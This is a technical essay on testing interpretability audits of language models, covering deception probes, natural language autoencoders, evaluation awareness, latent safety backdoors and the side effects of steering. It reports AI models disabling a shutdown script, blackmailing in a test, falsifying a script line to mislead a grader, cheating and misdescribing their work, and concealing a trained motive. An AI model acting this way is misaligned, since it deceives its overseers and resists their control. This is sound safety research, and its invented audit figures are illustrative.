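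Most of the evidence on deception probes comes from small open models, because outside researchers can't read the activations of the leading commercial ones. Some evidence suggests that findings may carry over. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes moving probes from a Pythia model to one about twice the size, and moving vectors that change the language of a response from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes finding steering vectors in a small model and mapping them into a larger one. But these transfers are between closely related models, and topics and languages are easier targets than a model's intention to deceive. The size of a steering effect also varies between models.

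Small models are most useful for finding faults in a method. If a probe on a small model detects vocabulary rather than deception, a developer has good reason to check for the same fault in a larger one. A success on a small model is less informative, because the larger model may have learned to deceive in ways that the small one can't. Some failures are also uninformative, because a small model may lack the representation that the method looks for.

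Replication across models, sizes and training runs matters little for a claim about a monitor on one deployed model. Users of Claude need evidence that the probe works on Claude with new data, at the numerical precision used in deployment, and after each update. Whether it also works on Gemma is irrelevant to them. For such claims, tests within the model should come first.

Results from other models still matter for two reasons. If a team tried a procedure on ten models and reported only the one on which it worked, the success may have been luck. Developers also replace their models, and when the new model comes from a new training run, results from the old one are results from a different model. Cooney and colleagues tried to improve a deception probe on 31 models, and their attempt helped on some and hurt on others, so a developer can't assume that a change that worked on the last model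 will work on the next.

### The invented audit on other models

The auditors first train five probes on their own model, each on a different random half of the role-play scenarios in the larger data set, and test each probe on the remaining half. The probes perform similarly, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.89, but the average cosine similarity between their directions is only 0.35, so the direction depends heavily on which scenarios were in the sample. The steering and ablation results from the original probe therefore describe one of many directions that detect these lies about equally well. Difference-in-means directions from the same halves have an average similarity of 0.92, so they are a better choice for further interventions.

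The auditors then pick two open models from other families before seeing any results. For each model, they use validation data to choose the layer and train a new probe. They also repeat the test in which they ablated directions until no new probe could detect lies. Without an intervention, each model lies on all 50 test prompts.

| Model | AUROC for role-played lies | Lies after ablating the directions found | Lies after ablating as many random directions |
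|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 8 billion parameters | 0.88 | 33 | 49 |
| Second family, 9 billion | 0.85 | 35 | 50 |
| Third family, 14 billion | 0.90 | 48 | 49 |

The probing procedure works on all three models, but only two show evidence that lying depends on the information the probes detect. In the 14-billion-parameter model, which has the best probe, removing this information makes almost no difference to its lying. The model may lie through another mechanism, or use the information at a different layer.

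Finally, the developer releases a fine-tuned update of the original model. The auditors run the old probe on it unchanged. The probe's AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.79, and at the old threshold it flags 27 of the 50 truthful answers from sellers whose cars have no fault, up from 12. A new probe, trained on the updated model's activations, scores 0.87. The developer can reuse the procedure, but each update needs a new probe, a new threshold and another round of tests before anyone relies on the alarms.

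## Checking internal findings against behaviour

Most scores in the invented audit measure how well a probe sorts answers that the auditors already labelled. A behavioural benchmark adds an outcome measured independently of the activations. It is a fixed set of situations with a rule for grading what the model does in each, and whoever applies the rule never sees the internal readings. If an internal finding concerns a tendency to deceive, it should predict these grades.

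Agreement between the internal and behavioural measurements is informative only if they could have disagreed, so the benchmark needs situations that were not used to build the probe. The auditors should also write down their predictions before grading begins.

### Three designs

In the simplest design, the auditor uses a probe to read the activations at the end of the prompt, records a prediction of the model's behaviour and then lets the model answer. The auditor also needs a baseline prediction made without access to the activations, such as one from a second language model that sees only the prompt. If the probe predicts lies with an AUROC of 0.80 and the baseline reaches 0.79, the activations add almost no predictive information, although 0.80 looks respectable on its own.

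Another design compares steered with unsteered behaviour on the same prompts. Only prompts where the outcome changes are informative. Suppose steering makes the model misbehave on nine prompts where it had behaved well, and behave well on one where it had misbehaved. If steering made no difference, each of these ten changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the exact McNemar test gives a 2.1 percent probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction.

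Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which intervening on a model's internal representations changed the result of a safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 percent of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests, so Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. They had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

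The rise in blackmail under steering suggests that the clean result depended partly on the model recognising the tests. But Google DeepMind warns that a side effect of the steering is hard to rule out. Several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. This design therefore needs random directions as matched controls and a rule for choosing the direction in advance.

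In the third design, one team trains a tendency into a model, and another tries to find it without being told what it is. The right answer is known, which is almost never true of a production model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. They translated the difference between each altered model's activations and the original model's into English, and recovered the word for most of the models.

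A planted tendency may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. A secret word, for example, is a single concept that training has strongly reinforced, and auditors can compare the altered model with the original, which they can't do for a new production model. Tests on planted models are therefore better evidence that a method doesn't work than that it will work on production models.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns

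Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders (NLAs) is worth following in detail because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used all three designs. An NLA's verbaliser describes an activation h in English, and its reconstructor turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Both start as copies of the model under study. Training has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
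2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations and earns a higher reward the closer ĥ comes to h. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from its starting point.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start alone reaches 0.3 to 0.4, about half of what the finished NLAs reach. In some early runs without a warm start, the FVE rose while the descriptions degenerated into garbled text.

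A high FVE shows that a description identifies the activation, but the description can still be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this its main objection. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "a recipe" whenever the activation encoded suspicion of a test, and "a test" whenever it encoded a recipe. The reconstructor would learn to swap them back, and the FVE would not fall.

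Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the descriptions probably don't hide information in their wording or order. This check can't detect a consistently wrong label, such as "a recipe" used for something else, because paraphrasing and translation preserve the label's meaning. The warm start makes such a crude swap unlikely, but it introduces its own bias because its summaries are another model's guesses about internal processing, based only on the text.

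Some claims in the descriptions are about the text the model was reading, so the researchers could check them. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that claims about general themes were right about 64 percent of the time and claims about specific details 24 percent of the time. Claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. Nobody can check claims about the model's own thinking this way, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be more accurate.

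Researchers disagree about whether training makes invented details more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that, during standard NLA training on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, unsupported details increased while the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. If so, a description can pass a behavioural test because its theme is right, even though most of its details are wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately, which is also sensible for a safety report that quotes such a description.

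### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and in one transcript its written reasoning never mentioned a test. The NLA's descriptions of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

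To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each. A grading model then judged whether each description referred to a test. Mentioning the format of the task, such as an Indian chemistry exam, did not count. A transcript was marked as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions was positive. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97 percent of them.

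The rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model's output never mentioned being tested. For comparison, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic. It marked two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

A transcript counts as aware if just one of its 50 descriptions is marked that way, so even rare errors can affect the results. If one description in a thousand were a false positive, about 5 percent of transcripts would count as aware. Two of the 50 coding transcripts did, which suggests that errors are no more common than that, but the exact 95 percent interval runs from 0.5 to 13.7 percent. A rate just above 5 percent is therefore hard to distinguish from the background rate of false positives, and only the evaluations with much higher rates provide good evidence.

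No one can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief and checked whether the NLA's measurements changed accordingly.

| What the researchers changed | What the NLA measured |
|---|---|
| Evaluations compared with real use | More awareness on evaluations |
| Steering towards or away from evaluation awareness | More or less awareness, as expected, on all six evaluations tested |
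| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | Equal or less awareness on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within noise |

These checks are useful, but each result has another possible explanation. Adding a direction for "this is a test" should make any working reader of activations report a test, whether or not the unsteered model represented one. The steering result therefore shows that the NLA can read the concept when it is present. The rewritten prompts changed the text as well as how the model probably interpreted it. A chemistry question written as a message from someone in a laboratory looks less like an exam, and the verbaliser, itself a capable language model, may infer "exam" from traces of the format even if the model under study did not represent the prompt as one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could make inferences beyond what the activation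 encodes.

In the blackmail test, the model sometimes said outright that it suspected a test, so the NLA's results can also be checked against the transcript. The NLA detected this suspicion less often than the model stated it. The random sample of 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage in a response of several thousand tokens, and the NLA's descriptions of tokens right beside such passages did not mention a test either. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, since a rate of 20 percent does not mean that the model suspects a test 20 percent of the time.

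There is good evidence that Opus 4.6 carried unspoken information about being tested. The evidence that this information changed its behaviour is much weaker, because the three checks compare internal measurements with conditions, not with what the model did.

Other parts of the same audit did check internal readings against outside evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the switch, which led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data but not the answers. They searched for such data and found it. This is persuasive because the descriptions led to a specific prediction that could easily have been wrong.

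In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but hinted in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model gave odd numbers more often than when steered in a random direction, and every answer was still a number. But the effect was fragile, and the original behaviour did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

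### An audit with a known answer

The planted-tendency test targeted a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included fabricated documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The biases ranged from rewarding chocolate in recipes to penalising advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal this.

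An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. A run succeeded if the agent's report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited biases in reward models. Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12 percent of runs, according to The Decoder, while agents limited to conversation or sparse autoencoders almost never did. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions referred to known biases of reward models.

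The agent with an NLA did better than methods that found nothing, but it still failed in 88 percent of runs. If runs were independent, a developer who launched 20 would have a 92 percent chance of at least one success, but would then have to tell the correct reports from the wrong ones. The benchmark provides little help with that because its only target has a hidden motive, so it can't measure how often the agent would report a hidden motive in an ordinary model.

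The choice of layer also mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model described individual biases but never the idea behind them. Without such earlier work, an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read.

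When the agents could search the documents used in the first stage of training, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no further benefit. An auditor with access to the relevant training data should search it first.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness also makes the behavioural benchmark less reliable. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model treats the situation as a test, s its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and u its rate in the rest. The benchmark measures

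measured rate = (1 − a)u + as

Suppose the model misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it does not detect a test, and never when it does. If it detects 80 percent of the benchmark's tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2 percent. If its successor detects 98 percent, the measured rate is 0.2 percent. The successor looks ten times safer, although it misbehaves just as often when it does not detect a test.

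In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The comparison covers one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The 34 percent may understate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when it does not suspect a test, because it could have recognised some of the tests without the extra line.

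Anthropic now reports internal measurements of this problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company used an investigator with interpretability tools to examine transcripts from its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of them, a judging model concluded that internal signs of evaluation awareness were connected to a concrete choice Mythos made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed Mythos's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious gap, because readers need u to judge the model's safety in deployment. They can't calculate u from the formula, because the 43 percent is a judging model's reading of the evidence, not a calibrated value of a.

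Auditors need behavioural tests to check whether an internal reading means anything, and they may need internal readings to tell whether the model behaved naturally in those tests. More realistic tests and samples of real use help with both.

### The audit gap

Both kinds of evidence can also fail to reveal that a small change would make a model harmful. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with three small open models in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*. They made an altered version of each that refused harmful requests as reliably as the original but complied when someone slightly changed its activations at a middle layer.

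They first ran two static audits, which observe a model without altering it. One graded the model's answers to ordinary questions, harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a refusal). The other used a probe trained on the original model to separate refusals from compliant answers. Then they ran a latent attack, in which an optimiser searches for a small change to the activations that makes the model comply. They did not give the optimiser the change that the altered models were built to respond to. As a control, they made random changes of the same size.

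| Measurement (original / altered) | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests | 0 / 0% | 2 / 0% | 13 / 5% |
| Complied with jailbreaks | 7 / 0% | 0 / 33% | 20 / 27% |
| Probe's score gap between compliant answers and refusals | 0.995 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.995 | 0.989 / 0.988 |
| Complied under latent attack | 3 / 54% | 9 / 86% | 48 / 82% |
| Complied under random changes | 1 / 0% | 5 / 1% | 12 / 7% |
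| Latent Vulnerability Score | 0.22 / 0.56 | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 0.22 |

The latent attack succeeded on 54 to 86 percent of prompts with the altered models and 3 to 48 percent with the originals. Random changes succeeded on at most 12 percent, so the altered models were not simply easy to disrupt. Jiang and colleagues use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what static audits certify and what an intervention can cause.

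The Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS) measures how much safety a model loses for a given amount of interference. Let S(y) be a harmlessness score for the normal answer, S(y′) the score for the answer under attack, and ‖δ‖ the length of the change to the activations.

LVS = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (ln(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

If a change of length 5 lowers the harmlessness score from 2.0 to 0.6, the LVS is 1.4/1.79 = 0.78. If the same loss takes a change of length 10, the LVS is 0.58. A model's score is the median over prompts. A model that is already harmful scores near zero because its harmlessness score has little room to fall, so a low LVS is reassuring only if the model also behaves well when unaltered. Activations differ in scale between models, so the ratio of altered to original scores (2.5 to 3.1 here) is more meaningful than the scores alone. For Qwen, the paired difference in LVS was too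 uncertain to exclude zero.

A pass on the static audits was weaker evidence than it sounds. The jailbreak test had 15 prompts. The altered Llama model complied with five and the original with none, a difference just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.0625, exact McNemar test). A larger test might well have detected it. Jiang and colleagues later ran an automated search for text that would break the models' refusals, and it succeeded on 52 percent of requests with the altered Llama and 16 percent with the original.

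The probe also had an easy task, because it read activations from the answer, and a refusal and a compliant answer differ in almost every word. At the last token of the prompt, activations in the altered models' middle layers had moved almost all the way towards those of an openly harmful version. An auditor would not normally have a harmful version to compare with, but a different static audit might still have detected the shift. The experiment therefore shows only that these particular audits missed the problem.

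It also shows only that such models are possible. Jiang and colleagues built them on purpose and do not claim that ordinary training produces them. They ran similar interventions on four released models with safety training, and none showed a large gap. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests when steered, compared with 8 under a random direction (p = 0.008) and about 9 with no intervention. The effect is therefore modest, and the comparison relies on a single random direction. A fifth model, whose safety training had been removed, complied with most requests under both steering and a random direction.

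Even if the four models with safety training were a random sample, finding no large gap in any of them would still be consistent with large gaps in up to 53 percent of such models.

How much the audit gap matters depends on what access people have to the model. Anyone can alter the activations or weights of an openly released model, so its developer should test how small changes to them affect its behaviour. For a model that users can access only through text, resistance to jailbreaks is more directly relevant.

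### Does an internal audit beat reading the transcript?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that researchers should judge their methods by whether they help with useful tasks. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations. It now considers this a mistake, because nobody knew how useful a given improvement in reconstruction was. When the team tried a practical task, it expected probes built on sparse autoencoder features to generalise better to new data, but mostly they did not. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) by a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is also a measure of reconstruction, so the same doubt applies to it.

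The team recommends choosing a task that stands in for the real goal and adding complexity only if the simplest methods fail. It prefers evidence that someone could state without interpretability terms. For example, "steering with this vector increases blackmail" is better evidence than "this feature is causally meaningful". The team also warns that a task can be misleading. A lie detector that only picks up a model writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

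In one investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, researchers used a simple method and did not need to examine the model's activations. While solving maths problems, the model sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether to prioritise finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

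*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to this standard because work on internals takes extra resources but has to compete with methods that don't, so research survives by beating baselines rather than by producing understanding. A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. These are reasonable objections to using the standard to allocate all research funding, and Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should do curiosity-driven work. They have little force when a developer is deciding whether to rely on an audit, because the developer should read the transcript instead if doing so catches more lies with fewer resources.

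The evidence on whether internal audits do better than reading transcripts is mixed. On seven of Anthropic's evaluations, the NLA found signs of awareness that the transcripts lacked, but on the blackmail test, the transcripts showed more. In an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro after being told not to and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the written output never mentioned. Anyone could see that the line was false by reading the rest of the script, but the activations added evidence about the line's purpose, which helps in deciding how worried to be.

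Reading transcripts also takes care. When peralice skimmed the attempts that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 had described its work so convincingly that the grader seemed wrong, but the model had misdescribed its code. A fair comparison should therefore give the transcript reader enough time and access to the files.

The simpler methods need less compute than an NLA, and a probe needs far less. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. NLAs may become more worthwhile relative to the simpler methods as models write down less of their reasoning, so developers should repeat the comparison for each new model.

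### Agreement and disagreement in the invented audit

A colleague of the auditors writes 200 new scenarios in which the model has a motive to mislead but no instruction to do so. The colleague grades the answers without seeing the activations and finds 80 lies. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicts which answers will be lies with an AUROC of 0.74. A second language model given only the prompt reaches 0.72, so the difference could easily be chance.

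The probe at the last token of the answer detects the lies with an AUROC of 0.86, while the second model reaches 0.97 by reading the transcript. The second model does so well because the prompt mentions the fault in the car. When the colleague hides that part from the second model, its AUROC falls to 0.61, below the probe's. The probe is therefore useful when a reader can't check the facts.

The colleague also prepares eight versions of the model, four of them with a planted habit of concealing faults, and asks the auditors to identify those four. They get three right. Someone guessing would get at least three right 24 percent of the time, so the result doesn't establish whether the auditors can detect the habit.

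The table sets out what to conclude from each combination of evidence, with the closest result from the invented audit.

| Internal reading | Behaviour | What to conclude | Invented audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Bad | The finding has support for this kind of case | Role-played and instructed lies |
| Warning | Good | A false alarm, or a tendency that the test did not bring out | 12 of 50 truthful sellers flagged; false alarms, because their answers were true |
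| No warning | Bad | The audit missed the problem and can't clear a model of it | Lies that please the user (AUROC 0.58) |
| No warning | Good | No problem appeared in these tests, which cannot prove absence | 49 of 50 truthful answers without role-play |
| No warning | Good until an intervention | An audit gap, if matched controls have less effect | No evidence of one: frank sellers denied the fault in 30 of 50 cases after the patch and 28 after the control |

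A warning combined with good behaviour is the hardest result to interpret. The auditors could check the sellers' answers against the facts, but a developer has no known facts against which to check a warning that a production model is concealing a motive. The developer can make the test more realistic, steer the model to reduce its evaluation awareness, and look for situations in which the supposed motive should produce bad behaviour. It should decide in advance how many of these predictions may fail before it drops the finding. Otherwise it can explain away any good behaviour as the model hiding its motive, and no result could count against the warning.

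## Testing that an intervention leaves capabilities and other behaviour intact

Steering cut the invented model's lies from 50 to 15, but it also made 13 of the 50 answers incoherent. A model that can't write coherently tells few lies, so a fall in lying is an improvement only if the model can still do its job. Checking what else an intervention changes also helps test whether its direction represents the concept it is labelled with, because an intervention with broad effects is weak evidence that it does.

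### Safer, or just less able?

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) used an optimiser to alter a steering vector so that the steered model would resist jailbreaks. They normally required the vector to keep its intended effect without increasing refusals of harmless requests. When they dropped both constraints on Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks succeeded slightly less often than on the unsteered model and less often than with any other version of the vector, so a test of jailbreaks alone would have ranked this version first. But refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points, and the score for the intended behaviour, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), fell by 4.15 on a ten-point scale.

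The problem of labels is less obvious. Suppose that steering along an "honesty" direction makes a model lie less, write half as much and refuse more requests. The direction might represent caution or brevity, and the fall in lying could follow from either. Specificity measures how far an intervention's effect is concentrated on its target:

specificity = |change in target behaviour| / average |change in other behaviours|

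If steering lowers the rate of lying by 30 percentage points and moves four other measures by 5, 2, 1 and 0 points, the average side effect is 2 points and the specificity is 30/2, or 15. Specificity depends heavily on which other measures are chosen. Adding ten measures that nobody expected to change, and that don't change, would raise it to 52.5 even though the intervention is no better.

A representation's label can still be correct when intervening on it changes other behaviours. For example, a model that became more honest should also flatter its users less. Auditors should therefore write down in advance which other behaviours should change if the label is right, and test some that should not.

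### Side effects across nine areas of safety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured such effects on a larger scale. Their benchmark, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, uses 18 data sets to cover nine areas, or "perspectives":

- refusal of harmful requests
- implicit bias and explicit bias, counted separately
- hallucinations that conflict with a supplied text, and hallucinations that invent outside facts, also counted separately
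- social behaviours, such as flattery and posing as a human
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which includes resisting common misconceptions
- normative judgement, meaning everyday morality and political views

They tested Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods.

| Method | How it finds a direction | How it intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference-in-means | Ablates the direction throughout the model |
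| ACE | Difference-in-means | Ablates it at one layer, then restores the average level found in the negative examples |
| CAA | Difference-in-means on multiple-choice prompts | Adds it at one layer, after the user's instruction |
| PCA | The direction along which the examples vary most | Adds it at one layer, at every token |
| LAT | The main direction of difference between randomly paired examples | Adds such directions at several layers |

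In their main experiments, Siu and colleagues steered the models to hallucinate less, show less bias, and stop refusing harmful requests. They included the last intervention, a jailbreak, to measure how well a model resists jailbreaks and how closely its safety mechanisms are tied to its other behaviour. They did not test steering towards refusal, which tends to make a model refuse everything.

Let y be the score on a data set before steering and y′ the score after it, both from 0 to 1. The benchmark has one formula for the intended effect and one for the side effects:

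effectiveness = average over target data sets of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

entanglement = √(average over all other data sets of (y′ − y)²)

Suppose steering raises the score on one target data set from 0.60 to 0.80, which is half of the possible improvement, and on another from 0.90 to 0.92, which is a fifth. Effectiveness is the average of these fractions, 0.35. On four other data sets, the scores change by −0.10, −0.04, 0 and +0.02. Entanglement is the square root of the average squared change, which is 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points. The ratio of effectiveness to entanglement, 6.4, is one measure of specificity.

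Squaring gives large changes more weight and hides their sign, so Siu and colleagues also split squared entanglement into harmful and beneficial parts. In the example, two of the four changes are harmful, but they make up 97 percent of the squared total. In the real results, about half of the side effects were also harmful (515 of 990, with 343 beneficial and 132 zero), but these tended to be larger and accounted for 84.3 percent of the measured entanglement. The calculation leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as harm.

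These interventions had already passed a filter on how much they changed the model's output. For each candidate layer and strength, Siu and colleagues compared next-token probabilities with and without steering on ordinary instructions. They discarded the candidate if the average KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, exceeded 0.1. If only two tokens were possible, a shift in one token's probability from 90 to 75 percent would pass, but a shift to 70 percent would fail. For DIM on Gemma, no refusal direction passed.

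Side effects remained after the filter. The table gives average entanglement in percentage points, again without political views.

| Steered behaviour | Reasoning | Epistemic integrity | Everyday morality | Social behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9 | 6.6 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Hallucination | 1.1 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| Bias | 0.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

Steering barely changed reasoning, whichever behaviour it targeted. An auditor who tested only reasoning would have missed nearly all of the damage. Some individual changes were also much larger than the averages, with social behaviours worsening by up to 76 percent and everyday morality by up to 26 percent. Steering against hallucination moved political views by as much as 25 percent to the right in one case and 28 percent to the left in another. Suppressing refusal badly damaged Llama's scores on explicit bias and morality but had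 almost no effect on Qwen's.

No method was best in every case. DIM and ACE were the most effective at suppressing refusal, while steering against bias never reached 20 percent effectiveness. Even so, LAT's ratio of effectiveness to entanglement for bias on Qwen was 8.4, close to ACE's 9.7 for refusal. A weak intervention can score well on this ratio because it also has little effect on other behaviours, so an audit should report both effectiveness and entanglement.

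When Siu and colleagues removed the filter, steering became more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which intervenes only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the target prompts. For refusal, it was as effective as unfiltered steering, with little more entanglement than filtered steering. It worked poorly for bias because the bias prompts looked too much like ordinary instructions, so the condition triggered when it should not have.

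The exact figures for social behaviours may be unreliable, because each data set has only about 110 prompts and the judging model agrees only moderately well with humans (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71). Entanglement also can't be negative, so chance changes push it above zero, and an auditor needs to know what random directions of the same length would score. But chance probably doesn't explain the general pattern, since reasoning scores changed by only about one point at most under the same interventions.

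### What tests of general ability miss

Many steering studies check for damage to capabilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) paired MMLU with TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and also measured how often jailbreaks succeeded. The study steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards or away from nine traits, such as sycophancy and openness, and none of the vectors targeted refusal.

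Depending on the trait, steering raised the jailbreak success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The largest change in exam score was under five points in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and exam, and Li and colleagues conclude that steering preserves general capabilities. If they had run only the exams, they would have missed a serious loss of safety.

The evidence for preserved ability is weaker than this summary implies. Llama 7B lost up to 8.5 points on MMLU, and Qwen 7B gained up to 12.3, which is also a large unintended change. Gemma scored 22.0 percent with and without steering, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so its score could not have revealed a loss. The scores of all four Qwen models on TriviaQA were identical to one decimal place in every steered condition. Steering may have had no effect on such short answers, but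 an auditor who saw this should check that the steering was switched on.

Some of the vectors made the models more resistant to jailbreaks. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, for example, reduced jailbreaks on most models, but it also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models. This vector happened to point partly along the refusal direction. For five of the six models, overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85 percent of the variation in how the nine vectors affected one type of jailbreak.

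In other work, an exam did detect the damage. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used a system prompt to make Llama-3.3-70B conceal its own mistakes, then compared three methods of steering it back towards honesty. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token's activation. The other two methods change a token's activation only if it falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. The target method moves it to a fixed point well inside the honest side, while the mirror method moves it by an amount proportional to its distance from the boundary.

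| Method | Honesty (0–100) | Coherence (0–100) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 82.2% |
| Uniform | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |

The target method produced the most honest model, but that model's MMLU score fell by 16 points. The coherence scores barely reflected this loss, since a model can write fluently while being wrong much more often. The target and mirror methods differ by only two points on coherence but by 13 on MMLU.

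Herbster and colleagues trace the capability loss to neutral text, such as exam questions, which in this model falls near or below the honesty boundary. If the boundary is at 3 and the target at 5, the target method moves a neutral token at 2.9 by 2.1 units, while reflecting it across the boundary moves it by only 0.2. The real difference was probably larger, since the chosen setting placed the target 36 standard deviations above the average honest response. On Qwen3.6-27B, the target method preserved general ability.

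The loss also makes one of their most striking results harder to interpret. In a version of the game Among Us, two impostors deceive the other players, called crewmates. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49 to 95 percent with the target method and to 80 percent with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues attribute the gains to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduced capability. Their own MMLU result contradicts this for the target method on this model, so some of the crewmates' extra wins may have come from impostors playing badly. The result for the mirror method is better evidence, though it also lowered the MMLU score by about three points.

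### Can auditors predict side effects?

Nobody can test every behaviour, so it would help to know where to look. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in three models from the Gemma and Qwen families. For every steered behaviour, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths, four times each. A judging model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. They then fitted a straight line to the scores for each prompt:

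slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where α is the steering strength, ᾱ its average and s the score. If strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 give scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.7, the slope is 1.7/10 = 0.17. Over the full range of four units, the behaviour changes by 0.68 points.

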